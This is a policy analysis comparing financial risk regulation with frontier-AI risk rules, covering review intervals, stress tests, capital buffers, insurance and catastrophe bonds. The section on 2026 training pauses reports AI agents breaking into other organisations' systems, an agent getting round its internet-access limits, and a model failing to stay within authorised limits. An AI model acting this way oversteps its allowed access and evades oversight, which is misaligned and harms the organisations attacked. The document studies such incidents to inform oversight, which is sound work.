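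Suppose a benefits agency uses AI to decide 10,000 claims a day, of which 4,000 are urgent, and a trained official can decide ten a day without AI. If the agency switched off its AI, it would need 400 officials for the urgent claims. It can tolerate a growing backlog for two months and can train 100 new officials in that time. It can therefore stop using AI only if it still has at least 300 officials who know the work.

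The agency has 1,000 officials at the start of 2027. As AI takes over their work, the number falls by 15% a year, and those who remain lose 5% of their speed each year through lack of practice. The agency's capacity, measured in fully skilled officials, falls below 400 in spring 2031 and below 300 in summer 2032. If nobody's skills declined, it would reach 300 in 2034. An annual review would probably find nothing wrong, because the agency would be deciding claims faster and more cheaply every year. The agency might also pass a stress test in which the AI failed for a day.

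A trigger at 400 would give about 16 months' warning. The agency could then stop reducing its staff and have them decide some claims unaided. Sixteen months is less time than it seems, because only experienced officials can train new ones, and other agencies might need the same people. Banks face a similar problem when they all have to raise capital at once.

Park and colleagues model the loss of skills more generally. They write people's capability as H, from 0 to 1, and the share of work they delegate to AI as D. Capability changes at the rate

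dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD,

where α is the rate of learning, β is the rate of forgetting and ε, which equals 0.01, is a small allowance for relearning a skill from almost nothing. People learn only from the work they still do, and they learn faster if they have some skill to build on.

Park and colleagues estimated α as 0.013 and β as 0.004 from school mathematics results in 15 countries. With these values and a fixed level of delegation, capability eventually settles at about 70% if AI does half the work, 30% if it does 70% of it, and 4% if it does 80%. If a government waited for a large loss of skill before acting, a little more delegation could remove most of what was left.

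But 80% would be a poor choice of trigger, because the school data tracked the spread of the internet, not of AI. In the full simulation, delegation rises when AI outperforms people, and capability collapses once AI reaches about 85% of human performance. On the benchmarks that Park and colleagues used, GPT-4 had already passed this level in March 2023. Most people have not lost their professional skills since then, so either the collapse takes longer than three years or the benchmarks are a poor guide to how much work people hand over. Park and colleagues accept that their evidence supports the rates of decline better than the threshold.

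The table's one-in-five rule comes from the same model. When people did 20% of tasks without AI, they kept 92% more capability than in the baseline simulation. They could still have very little left. If baseline capability were 16%, the model's result when AI reaches 90% of human performance, the rule would raise it to only 31%.

The benefits agency could still retrain its staff over several years, at great expense, if ministers were willing. The whole country would reach the point of no return only if many organisations passed their own limits and nobody was able or willing to make them rebuild. The analyst therefore has to work further back and ask why ministers might refuse. The supplier might control the records, the budget might depend on tax from the supplier, or voters might trust AI's decisions more than those of officials. The office could watch for these problems by measuring how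 long it takes to move the records elsewhere, what share of tax revenue comes from wages, and how often claimants ask for a human decision.

### Why nobody can calculate a value at risk

Calculating a VaR requires probabilities for the possible losses, and there is no record of past losses from a society becoming unable to withdraw from AI. Kasirzadeh adds that accumulative risks are harder to model than single events because the harms interact over time.

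This matters a great deal in her scenario, which combines five kinds of harm. Suppose each has a 10% chance of becoming severe within a decade. If they are independent, the chance of all five is one in 100,000, which is too small for a 99.5% test over that decade to cover. If they always occur together, the chance is one in ten, and the test would have to cover it. Kasirzadeh argues that the harms reinforce each other, but nobody knows how strongly.

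Publishing the probabilities could also change them. Jedlička observes that a prediction about advanced AI can mobilise people who then prevent it from coming true.

The size of the loss is no easier to estimate. The benefits agency's accounts would show savings until it tried to stop relying on AI, and a country's ability to change course has no market price. Capital would also be of limited use, because money can't quickly restore a skill when nobody is left to teach it.

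The scenario gives ministers a minimum number of staff to protect and a date by which to act. In the example, the agency needs 300 trained officials and will fall below that number in 2032. If it would otherwise keep only 100, keeping another 200 at 60,000 each would cost 12 million a year. Ministers can decide whether the ability to switch off the AI is worth that much without knowing precisely how likely they are to need it. These figures are hypothetical, so ministers would first need better ones, some of which the agency could get by running one office without AI for a week.

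## How often AI risks must be assessed, and how far ahead

The benefits agency in the last example could monitor its own staffing, but the rules governments have written so far on catastrophic AI risk apply to the companies that train the models. Frontier developers must review or report on these risks at fixed intervals, mostly every three, six or twelve months. Where the rules also set how far ahead developers must look, the period is six or twelve months, no longer than the period covered by an insurer's annual capital requirement. That is too short for slow-onset harm, as it was for insurers. A yearly review can also be too infrequent to track the models' abilities, which may double several times before the next one.

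### Scenarios, tiers and forecasts in the European Code

The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms specific to such models. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. Its lead drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026, but companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

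A developer that signs the Code lists the systemic risks its model could pose and writes scenarios of how each might arise. It tests the model, uses the scenarios to work out the paths to harm, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then compares the results with "risk tiers" it defined in advance. The tiers must be measurable and based on model capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer must make it acceptable before going ahead, for example by adding safeguards or restricting who can use the model.

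The tiers therefore act as triggers, whereas insurers' climate scenarios under Solvency II have no comparable consequence. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that the tiers are valuable as a commitment, because companies have to decide which capabilities would be unacceptable before they have a finished model to sell. But each developer chooses its own tiers, so it could set them too high, much as an insurer can decide that a risk isn't material.

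A developer may express its probability estimates as a word such as "moderate". The Code also does not specify the period they cover, whereas an insurance supervisor would require a time horizon for a value at risk. A developer that reports a 1% chance of catastrophe might mean 1% a year, which is nearly 10% over a decade, or 1% for as long as the model is in use.

The Code does set periods for other parts of the process.

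| What the developer does | When | Period ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Full risk assessment | Before each release, and when events seriously weaken the case for an earlier one | None fixed |
| Lighter tests | At points the developer sets, such as an amount of computing power used in training | None fixed |
| Updated report on its most capable models | At least every six months, with exceptions | Development plans for the next six months |
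| Review of its whole safety framework | At least every 12 months | How it expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months |
| Forecast of the next risk tier | In the framework, which it keeps up to date | Until it expects to have a model beyond the highest tier already reached |

The forecast extends furthest into the future. It can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer has to explain the assumptions behind it. Unlike an annual value at risk, the forecast can show when a company needs to start building safeguards. If the company expects to reach the next tier in four to ten months, and the safeguards for that tier take six months to build, it should start building them now, even though its current model is still acceptable.

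The developer must also leave a safety margin when it judges whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment and for tests that miss some of what the model can do. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. The right size depends partly on how much the model can improve before the next assessment.

### High velocity and slow onset

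The Code lists six characteristics that help a developer decide whether a risk is systemic. One is "high velocity", because harm that arrives quickly can outpace attempts to limit it. Slow onset is not on the list, although slow harm can also outpace those attempts if nobody notices it.

A developer can still identify a slow risk. The gradual loss of professional skills, for example, has three of the listed characteristics, since it grows with the number of people who use AI, sets off other problems and is hard to reverse. The Code's examples of risks to consider include concentration of power and harm to economic security and democratic processes. Samwald and colleagues also expect developers to look for risks by extrapolating current rates of adoption, which are probably about the earliest evidence of a slow risk.

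The more serious obstacle is that a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Doctors can lose their skills by relying on a cheap, mediocre model, so a developer could reasonably conclude that the Code does not cover this risk.

Even if the developer includes it, the strictest duties may not apply. Tiers are compulsory for only four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For other risks, a developer may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable, in which case it needn't forecast anything. Loss of control is the closest of the four to the slow route, since it covers people losing the ability to direct or shut down a model. But the Code's examples of how this might happen concern the model's behaviour, such as deception. The benefits agency could switch off its AI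 at any time, but it couldn't pay the claims afterwards.

Assessing one model at a time also suits sudden harm better than slow-onset harm. Each new model may add only slightly to society's dependence on AI, and each assessment could honestly find the addition acceptable. Lloyd's syndicates similarly passed on asbestos liabilities while each year's accounts looked sound. A developer can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed, even if more and more hospitals depend on it. The developer must update its report if changes in use seriously undermine its reasons for thinking the model safe, but a few more hospitals each month would probably never do so.

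Developers may also delete records before slow-onset harms appear. A developer must keep its technical documentation for ten years after releasing a model, and its records of serious incidents for at least five. Many asbestos claims came far more than ten years after exposure. By 2045, a developer might have lawfully deleted the evidence an investigator would need to establish how a model released in 2026 had changed the way people worked.

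### Three state laws and the single incident

American laws on frontier AI are more explicit about what they leave out. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports that Illinois adopted SB 315 on 6 July 2026 and that it also takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws place their main duties on developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

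AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces California's definition of catastrophic risk. A frontier model must contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, "arising from a single incident". The model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evade the control of its developer or user. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same definition.

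Four hypothetical cases show what the definition excludes.

| Harm | Single incident? | Listed conduct? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model acting unsupervised carries out a cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage in one night | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model acting unsupervised defrauds 2,000 companies of $1 million each over three years | Probably not | Yes | Probably not |
| Sixty patients die over five years because doctors have lost the skill to work without AI | No | No | No |
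| A fault in the AI that handles benefit payments costs people $2 billion | Yes | No | No |

The laws therefore do exclude accumulated harm, but deleting "single incident" would extend them only to the fraud. The deaths and the payment failure would still be excluded because the model did nothing on the list. Most of the slow harm described in the previous section involves models doing what their users want, which is why people come to depend on them. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the final cyberattack would probably count as a catastrophic risk, but the decades of decline that made it so destructive would not.

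An earlier California draft was broader in one respect. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes a version that covered "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which would probably have included the three-year fraud. However, its threshold for deaths and injuries was 100 people instead of 50.

There are good reasons for a narrow definition. A company can tell when a single incident has happened, and a state can punish it for failing to report one. But if 60 patients die over five years in hospitals that use six companies' models, no developer could know that it had reached the threshold, and none may be mainly responsible. A government office that collects data from the hospitals could better assess the harm. The narrow definition is therefore a defect only if no other law or agency covers the harms it leaves out, which is largely the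 case at present.

The states' reviews could widen the definition of catastrophic risk, though California's is unlikely to. From January 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but it does not have to review the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's annual reports, which start in 2028, may recommend changes to any part of the law.

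### Every three months, every year

None of the three laws specifies how far ahead developers must look. California proposes that insurers plan for 2050, but the state's SB 53 covers any AI risk that is "foreseeable and material" without setting a time horizon. The intervals in SB 53 are for how often developers report.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the developer's safety framework | At least yearly | At least yearly | At least yearly |
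| Summaries of risk from the developer's own use of its models | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | The same, if the state agrees to the schedule | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Report of an imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
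| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |

The quarterly summaries are useful because they cover what developers do with models before anyone outside can use them. But the laws require developers to summarize "any assessment", not to carry out a new one every quarter. A developer that assessed its internal use once a year could have nothing to add in three of its four summaries. In California, a developer can also choose a different schedule by notifying the state in writing.

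New York developers must file a separate disclosure statement and renew it every two years or after a material change, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The statement keeps the state's register of companies current, but officials learn little from it about how the risks have changed.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies annual independent audits as the most significant difference between Illinois's law and those of the other two states. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. According to a California State Assembly staff analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them.

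According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses the internal controls meant to keep it compliant. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a move from transparency to verification. Under the bill, the developer can't make the auditor's fee depend on the result, and must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

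Auditing a company once a year is reasonable because its procedures usually change more slowly than its models. But a clean audit in March 2029 would show mainly that the developer had followed its procedures until then. It wouldn't show that its risk thresholds were low enough, or that a model it finished that June was safe. An auditor can also confirm that a company ran every test it promised and still miss that the tests had become too easy. OFHEO's unchanging mortgage model had this fault for years.

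### Risk reports and safety cases

Developers also assess risks under their own policies. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy for the third version, which centers on roadmaps of planned safety work and Risk Reports on its models (*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic, 2026). When it introduced this version, the company said it would publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report assesses the models and safeguards that exist when it is published, so readers can't assume its conclusion still holds if Anthropic trains a stronger model a month later.

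The rewrite also weakened Anthropic's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. There is a case for this change, since a pause by one company may achieve little if a less careful rival carries on. But a report that commits nobody to act has the same weakness as an insurer's climate scenario, however often it is published.

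In September 2026, OpenAI proposed making safety cases before training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use under stated conditions. Operators of nuclear plants have long written them. In AI training, a safety case would cover a stage of work instead of a period of time. If it relies on evidence that a model can't get around its restrictions, it should expire once further training has made the model substantially better at getting around them, even if only three weeks have passed.

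This would deal with the main problem with a calendar: training can speed up or slow down between reviews. It would work best if the developer also listed in advance what would invalidate the argument. The European Code already has a similar requirement that developers, when reporting on a model, describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold.

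The reliability of a safety case depends on who reviews it, and a developer that has spent a great deal on a training run wants the review to let it continue. Safety cases are also better suited to dangers that come from the model itself than to those that develop slowly across society. A developer could make a sound case before every stage of training for ten years while society lost the ability to do without its products.

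### Eightfold growth between annual reviews

The best-known measure of how quickly AI systems are improving comes from METR, a research organisation that tests them. It estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. This is unrelated to how far ahead a rule looks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 320 minutes in January. In March, METR corrected its method, which reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

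METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The strongest models now exceed that limit, so the test can't be used to estimate the latest growth rate with much confidence. In January METR found that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time at around four months, although the institute measured the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

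The table shows how much the time horizon would grow between reviews at each of these rates.

| Time between reviews | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 4 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times | 17 times |
| 24 months | 11 times | 64 times | About 290 times |

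An eightfold increase in the length of tasks a model can complete doesn't make it eight times as dangerous. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a model that fails half the time may be of little use to an attacker who gets only one attempt. But even at the slowest rate in the table, each annual review would cover a substantially different technology. The two-year row matters because the experts who led the drafting of the European Code suggested reviewing and updating it regularly, such as every two years, with emergency changes only in very rare cases. They also warned that it was "nobody's job" at the EU's AI Office to follow developments at the frontier, and wanted a foresight unit to do so.

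Infrequent checks can still work if the trigger is low enough. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when its time horizon reaches 16 hours, the time horizon doubles every four months, and the developer needs two months to put safeguards in place. If it tests its models every c months, the trigger should be no higher than

16 / 2^((c + 2)/4) hours.

The trigger can be 6.7 hours with a test every three months, but it has to be 4 hours with a test every six months and only 1.4 hours with a test every year. An annual cycle therefore either misses the danger or forces developers to install expensive safeguards on models that are still far from it, which gives them a commercial reason to test often. These figures also suggest a size for the safety margin in the European Code, but a sensible margin would be larger because real progress comes in jumps when a company finishes a new model.

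Successive AI models can move up a capability tier in less than a year. In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as "High" in cyber capability for the first time, as a precaution (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). On 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the next level, "Critical" (*Path to Astra*, OpenAI, 2026). A company that reviewed its models only every January would have found none at the High level in January 2026 and might have found a Critical model in January 2027, without having designed safeguards for the High level.

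OpenAI did not wait for an annual review. Developers test each important model before they release it, so when releases are a few months apart, the yearly deadline in the European Code is only a backstop. Testing before release is reassuring for models that reach the public, but less so for models that a company is still training or uses only internally.

### What stopped the training in 2026

Between July and September 2026, the two companies paused some of their work because something had gone wrong, not because a scheduled review was due. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About a week later, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. It then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and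 error, stayed on hold until 28 August.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. It stopped external cyber tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic, 2026). On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got round limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had announced a pause in other training of its most capable models. Press Trust of India linked the wider pause to the 20 September incident, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

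These pauses suggest that incidents are effective triggers. An incident is hard to dispute and embarrassing to ignore, and Anthropic paused some work even though it had weakened its pledge to do so. Insurers reacted similarly to Hurricane Andrew. But incidents prompt action only after someone has been harmed or nearly harmed. Some of Anthropic's faulty tests dated back to April, so an incident can also go unnoticed for months.

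Planned assessments have had some effect. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra would reach the Critical level, and it paused internal work on Astra where that work didn't meet stricter controls. A level defined in advance had led to action before OpenAI confirmed that the model had reached it, although the Hugging Face attack a few weeks earlier may have made managers more cautious. In late September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. Successful assessments attract less attention than break-ins, so the public record probably understates how often assessments change a decision.

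The American reporting rules might not have covered the incidents that stopped the training. Under California's definition, a break-in that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion is a critical safety incident only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls and this materially increased catastrophic risk. The European Code is broader here, requiring a developer to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved.

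All these events happened during tests or training, so an assessment just before release would have come too late. This supports OpenAI's idea of making a safety case before training continues, and the states' decision to ask about internal use. Agreeing in advance when work may resume would also be useful, because OpenAI said it would restart training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, which leaves the company to decide when that condition is met.

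Slow harm creates few incidents of this kind. If doctors' unaided performance falls by 2% a year, no single event alerts a hospital to the decline, as a break-in would. A government that wants the same prompt reaction has to cause a small failure deliberately, for example by running a trial week without AI, and decide beforehand what must happen if a hospital or benefits office can't cope.

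## Stress tests, capital buffers and insurance for AI: current practice and proposals

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee said that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises the conduct of British financial firms, must run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks caused by AI. The Bank has been working on AI scenarios, but these test banks, insurers and markets. They don't examine whether an AI developer could prevent a catastrophe or pay for one. Researchers have proposed rules for AI developers that draw on bank capital requirements, insurance and catastrophe bonds.

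### What the Bank of England is testing

The committee also accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. Deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) rejected this on the Bank's behalf on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She agreed that stress tests and scenarios were useful for AI but did not commit the Bank to a separate AI stress test.

Bank staff were instead working out how AI investment and adoption could affect the economy and financial markets, so that the Bank's broader stress testing would cover a wide enough range of outcomes, because lenders could lose money whether AI fails or succeeds. If AI disappoints investors, shares in AI companies could fall sharply, and the industry is borrowing more and more to build its infrastructure. If AI succeeds, it could ruin some of the software companies that have borrowed heavily from private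 lenders. Fears of this had already contributed to a fall in software shares in early 2026.

The Bank is also working with authorities abroad on simulations of AI agents that trade in financial markets, to find out when they might herd, meaning buy or sell together. Suppose ten funds each sell £1 billion of shares once the market's fall reaches a limit the fund has chosen, and every £1 billion sold lowers prices by another half a percentage point. If the limits are spread evenly from 3% to 12%, a 3% fall triggers only one fund, and the market ends up 3.5% down. If similar AI models have led all ten funds to choose 3%, the same fall makes them sell £10 billion, and the market ends up 8% down. Testing one fund at a time would not reveal this difference. Breeden added that the work could explore how to give trading agents objectives that take account of the public interest.

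By July the Bank was more worried about cyberattacks. Bailey (2026), the Bank's governor, wrote to the committee on 9 July that frontier AI could now plan and carry out cyber exploits by itself in test environments, although it still struggled to operate reliably and covertly in more realistic conditions. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had used three scenarios to explore whether attackers or defenders would gain more. In all three, AI could find many more software flaws for firms to fix. Anthropic claimed to have found 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software by 22 May. Repairing flaws on that scale is itself risky, because a bank that changes its systems in a hurry may break them.

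The Bank therefore expects its system-wide cyber stress tests to give more weight to disruption that hits many firms at once or spreads through shared technology suppliers. It is also considering whether critical services should have a stand-in facility to provide a minimum level of service. Such a facility would be a buffer of spare capacity, much like the benefits agency's trained officials, and would help more than extra capital in an outage.

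None of these exercises tests the AI itself. A bank could pass by restoring its payments quickly after an attack, even if the company whose model the attackers used had poor safeguards. The British rules on critical third parties could apply to AI companies directly. They let the Treasury designate a technology supplier whose failure would threaten financial stability, and the committee wanted the major AI and cloud providers designated by the end of 2026. The Treasury had designated no suppliers by April, and in July Bailey expected some designations within days. But designation concerns only the services that a supplier provides to financial firms, so it would not cover a model that helped somebody make a weapon.

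### Buffers made of restrictions

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes a system for AI developers that starts from Basel III, the international capital rules that bank supervisors agreed after the 2008 crisis. Supervisors had learned that checking banks one at a time could miss risks they all shared. Mehta argues that the same problem exists in AI, because a technique for getting around one company's safeguards may also work on its competitors' models. His proposal covers models that developers use internally, which are often more capable than the ones they sell.

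One layer of the system passes on warnings. Suppose an outside tester finds a way to make a company's internal AI agent ignore its restrictions. The tester reports this to a government coordinator, who judges its severity and looks for the same weakness at other companies. The coordinator then sends the report to experts already assigned to that type of threat, who follow an agreed plan, such as isolating a network or withdrawing access. For the United States, Mehta suggests two agencies in the Department of Commerce as coordinators, though neither can currently require companies to report.

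The other layer decides how tightly a developer must restrict each model, using three measures. The first estimates how much damage the model could do if it pursued goals its developer did not intend:

effective compute-at-risk = C × A × R,

where C is the computing power used to train the model, A is its autonomy and R is its reach, meaning the share of systems and users it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1. Mehta's example is a model with C = 3 × 10^26 operations, A = 0.70 and R = 0.15, which gives 3.15 × 10^25. But its developer has disclosed too little for an exact score, so the coordinator uses the top of the plausible range for each factor, 0.85 and 0.25. The result doubles to 6.4 × 10^25 and puts the model in the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10^25.

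The next measure is how many hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. Each hour counts for less if the testers depend on the developer or have limited access to the model.

| Testers | Hours worked | Weight for independence | Weight for access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
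| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours, so the developer is 412 short. Its own team would need another 1,373 hours, and the national institute would need 1,030 with its present access. If the developer gave the institute full access, the institute would need 412. The formula therefore rewards a developer for giving independent experts more access to its model.

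The last measure scores how consistently the model behaves safely when testers put it under pressure or change its circumstances. The example scores 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75. Because it has fallen short on testing as well, the developer must isolate the model from most of the network, stop it from writing to software that other systems use, and give it no new users or tools until independent experts have evaluated it. All these thresholds are illustrative.

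Mehta also wants the restrictions to tighten when the whole industry is advancing quickly and relax when progress slows. The coordinator would look back over a few weeks to a few quarters, a much shorter period than a credit cycle, which lasts years. A dangerous test result could trigger tighter controls at once.

This design is promising for sudden harm because it acts before anyone suffers a loss and doesn't require estimating the loss in money. It would do much less about slow-onset risks, because A and R measure each model relative to the most autonomous and most widely used models in the industry. If the leading model has 10 million users and another has 2 million, the second model's reach is 0.2. If both grow tenfold over the next five years, its reach is still 0.2, although ten times as many people depend on it. Relaxing the controls when progress slows is a similar flaw, because hospitals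 and benefits agencies can keep losing skills even when the technology has stopped improving. Adding an absolute measure of reach would fix much of this.

Developers would also try to improve their scores without becoming safer. Banks did this with Basel's risk weights, and supervisors responded by barring a bank's own model from reducing its requirement below 72.5% of the standard calculation. Mehta proposes standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, with outside audits. Somebody would have to keep the tables current, which OFHEO failed to do with its mortgage model. Mehta accepts the criticism that his scores could create false assurance, and wants to test them in a pilot first.

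### Capital as a share of revenue

An informal proposal on an online forum follows bank capital requirements more closely. A developer would hold a reserve, set as a percentage of the revenue from its models, against the risk that they pursue unintended goals. The reserve would be 1–3% for a specialised model whose outputs are mostly provably correct, 5–10% for a general model that had passed outside tests, and 20–35% or more for a highly capable model that nobody could verify. Because an opaque model would tie up more money, investors would value its developer less.

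A developer with $40 billion of revenue might have to hold $12 billion in capital at a 30% rate, or $4 billion if it qualified for a 10% rate. If capital costs 6% a year, the lower rate would save it $480 million annually, which is a serious reason to submit to an audit. The percentages are examples and don't come from any estimate of what a failure would cost.

Revenue is also a poor guide to danger. The break-ins of 2026 happened during tests and training, and a model still in training earns nothing, so a revenue-based rule would require no reserve for it. The reserve would have to consist of safe assets, because if a developer counted its data centres as capital, the disaster could destroy their value just when it most needed to sell them.

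### Compulsory insurance without captives

Insurers already carry a good deal of AI risk, often without having priced it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of their exposure to AI agents comes from general liability, cyber and professional policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Some insurers have begun to add exclusions. Past claims are little help in pricing the risk because the technology changes faster than the data accumulates. The report proposes using tests of the AI system instead, and argues that companies could buy cover in the billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers worked together. For now, it advises insurers to exclude risks they can't yet handle, such as the failure of a model that thousands of customers depend on.

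Such exclusions leave the catastrophes uninsured. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that governments should require the few companies at the frontier to insure against them. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophic risks, and the insurer could not exclude biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. Trout, who was also lead author of the report discussed above, works for a company that underwrites AI risks. The company did not fund the article but has an obvious interest in the subject.

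He would bar pure captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. If Google could use one, the premium would just move from one part of the group to another, and the executives who were optimistic enough to build the model would in effect judge how dangerous it was. An outside insurer could demand information, inspect the developer's work and refuse cover if the safeguards were too weak.

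Finding an outside insurer would be hard. Trout expects, from conversations with the industry, that a few specialists might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6–10% of the limit. Private insurers would probably refuse to cover more than about $500 million. He suggests that developers form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, and that the government threaten to make existing insurers provide the cover jointly if the developers don't. The American nuclear industry has both kinds of insurer. American Nuclear Insurers, which grew out of the joint approach, employs nuclear engineers, regularly inspects power plants and sets its premiums partly on what it finds.

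A mutual would have good reasons to pay for safety research, since its members would share the benefits, but it would be much worse at spreading losses. If five developers own it equally and one causes a $2 billion loss, the other four in effect pay $1.6 billion of it. If one flaw affects three of them, claims could reach $6 billion. Insurance normally works because most customers have no claim in a given year, but a handful of companies with similar models, chips and methods could all have claims in the same year.

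A monopoly insurer might also discourage higher standards. Under negligence law, a developer pays only if it was careless, and courts judge carelessness largely by what other companies do. An insurer that covers the whole industry could therefore reduce claims by keeping everyone's standards low. Trout prefers strict liability, which makes a developer pay for the harm it causes however careful it was, so the insurer can reduce its costs only by preventing harm.

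He is fairly optimistic that insurers could price the risk, because they have coped with nuclear accidents and pandemic deaths. But they were unprepared for dangers they had not considered, including the attacks of September 2001 and the long business closures of COVID-19. This suggests that insurers can manage without much data if someone has made them consider the event.

### Catastrophe bonds

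For losses too large for ordinary insurance, Trout and colleagues recommend considering catastrophe bonds, along with a mutual for developers, special liability rules and government support. Investors in a catastrophe bond put their money into a separate account that holds safe assets. If a specified disaster happens before the bond matures, typically in about three years, the money goes to the company that issued the bond. Otherwise the investors get their money back, and they earn extra interest for taking the risk. Alphabet, Google's parent company, used these bonds for earthquake cover in 2020.

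Bonds have two advantages over a developer's own capital. The money is already in the account, so it doesn't depend on the developer's survival. Investors can also sell the bond at any time, so its price reflects outsiders' view of the risk. Mehta notes that AI has no market in which lenders and trading partners continuously reassess how dangerous a developer is. Bonds could create such a market. If investors wanted an extra 2% a year to hold a bond that would lose everything in an AI disaster, they would presumably put the annual chance of one at no more than about 2%.

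But the bond contract must define the disaster precisely. Seismologists can measure an earthquake within minutes, whereas a legal dispute over whether developers had lost control of a model could last years. A bond that paid out when a single cyberattack had cost $10 billion would be easier to write, but it would cover only that risk. Hospitals would have to agree on how to measure a gradual loss of professional skill before anyone could write a workable trigger for it.

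### Putting numbers on stories

Both insurers and bond investors need probabilities for events that have never happened. In 2023 the US Treasury's terrorism insurance programme asked insurers to imagine that a car bomb had spread radioactive caesium over central Atlanta. The programme specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction, and insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes making this a routine exercise for frontier AI.

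An agency would write a detailed account of a catastrophe, such as a terrorist using AI to make a nerve agent and releasing it on the New York subway. Underwriters would then estimate how likely it was and how much it would cost. The agency would add their figures to those for other scenarios and actual disasters, publish the total, and repeat the process with a new scenario. If λ is the estimated number of such events per year and ξ is the average loss from each, the expected annual loss is λ × ξ. An attack with an annual probability of 0.2% and a cost of $30 billion adds $60 million to the expected annual loss.

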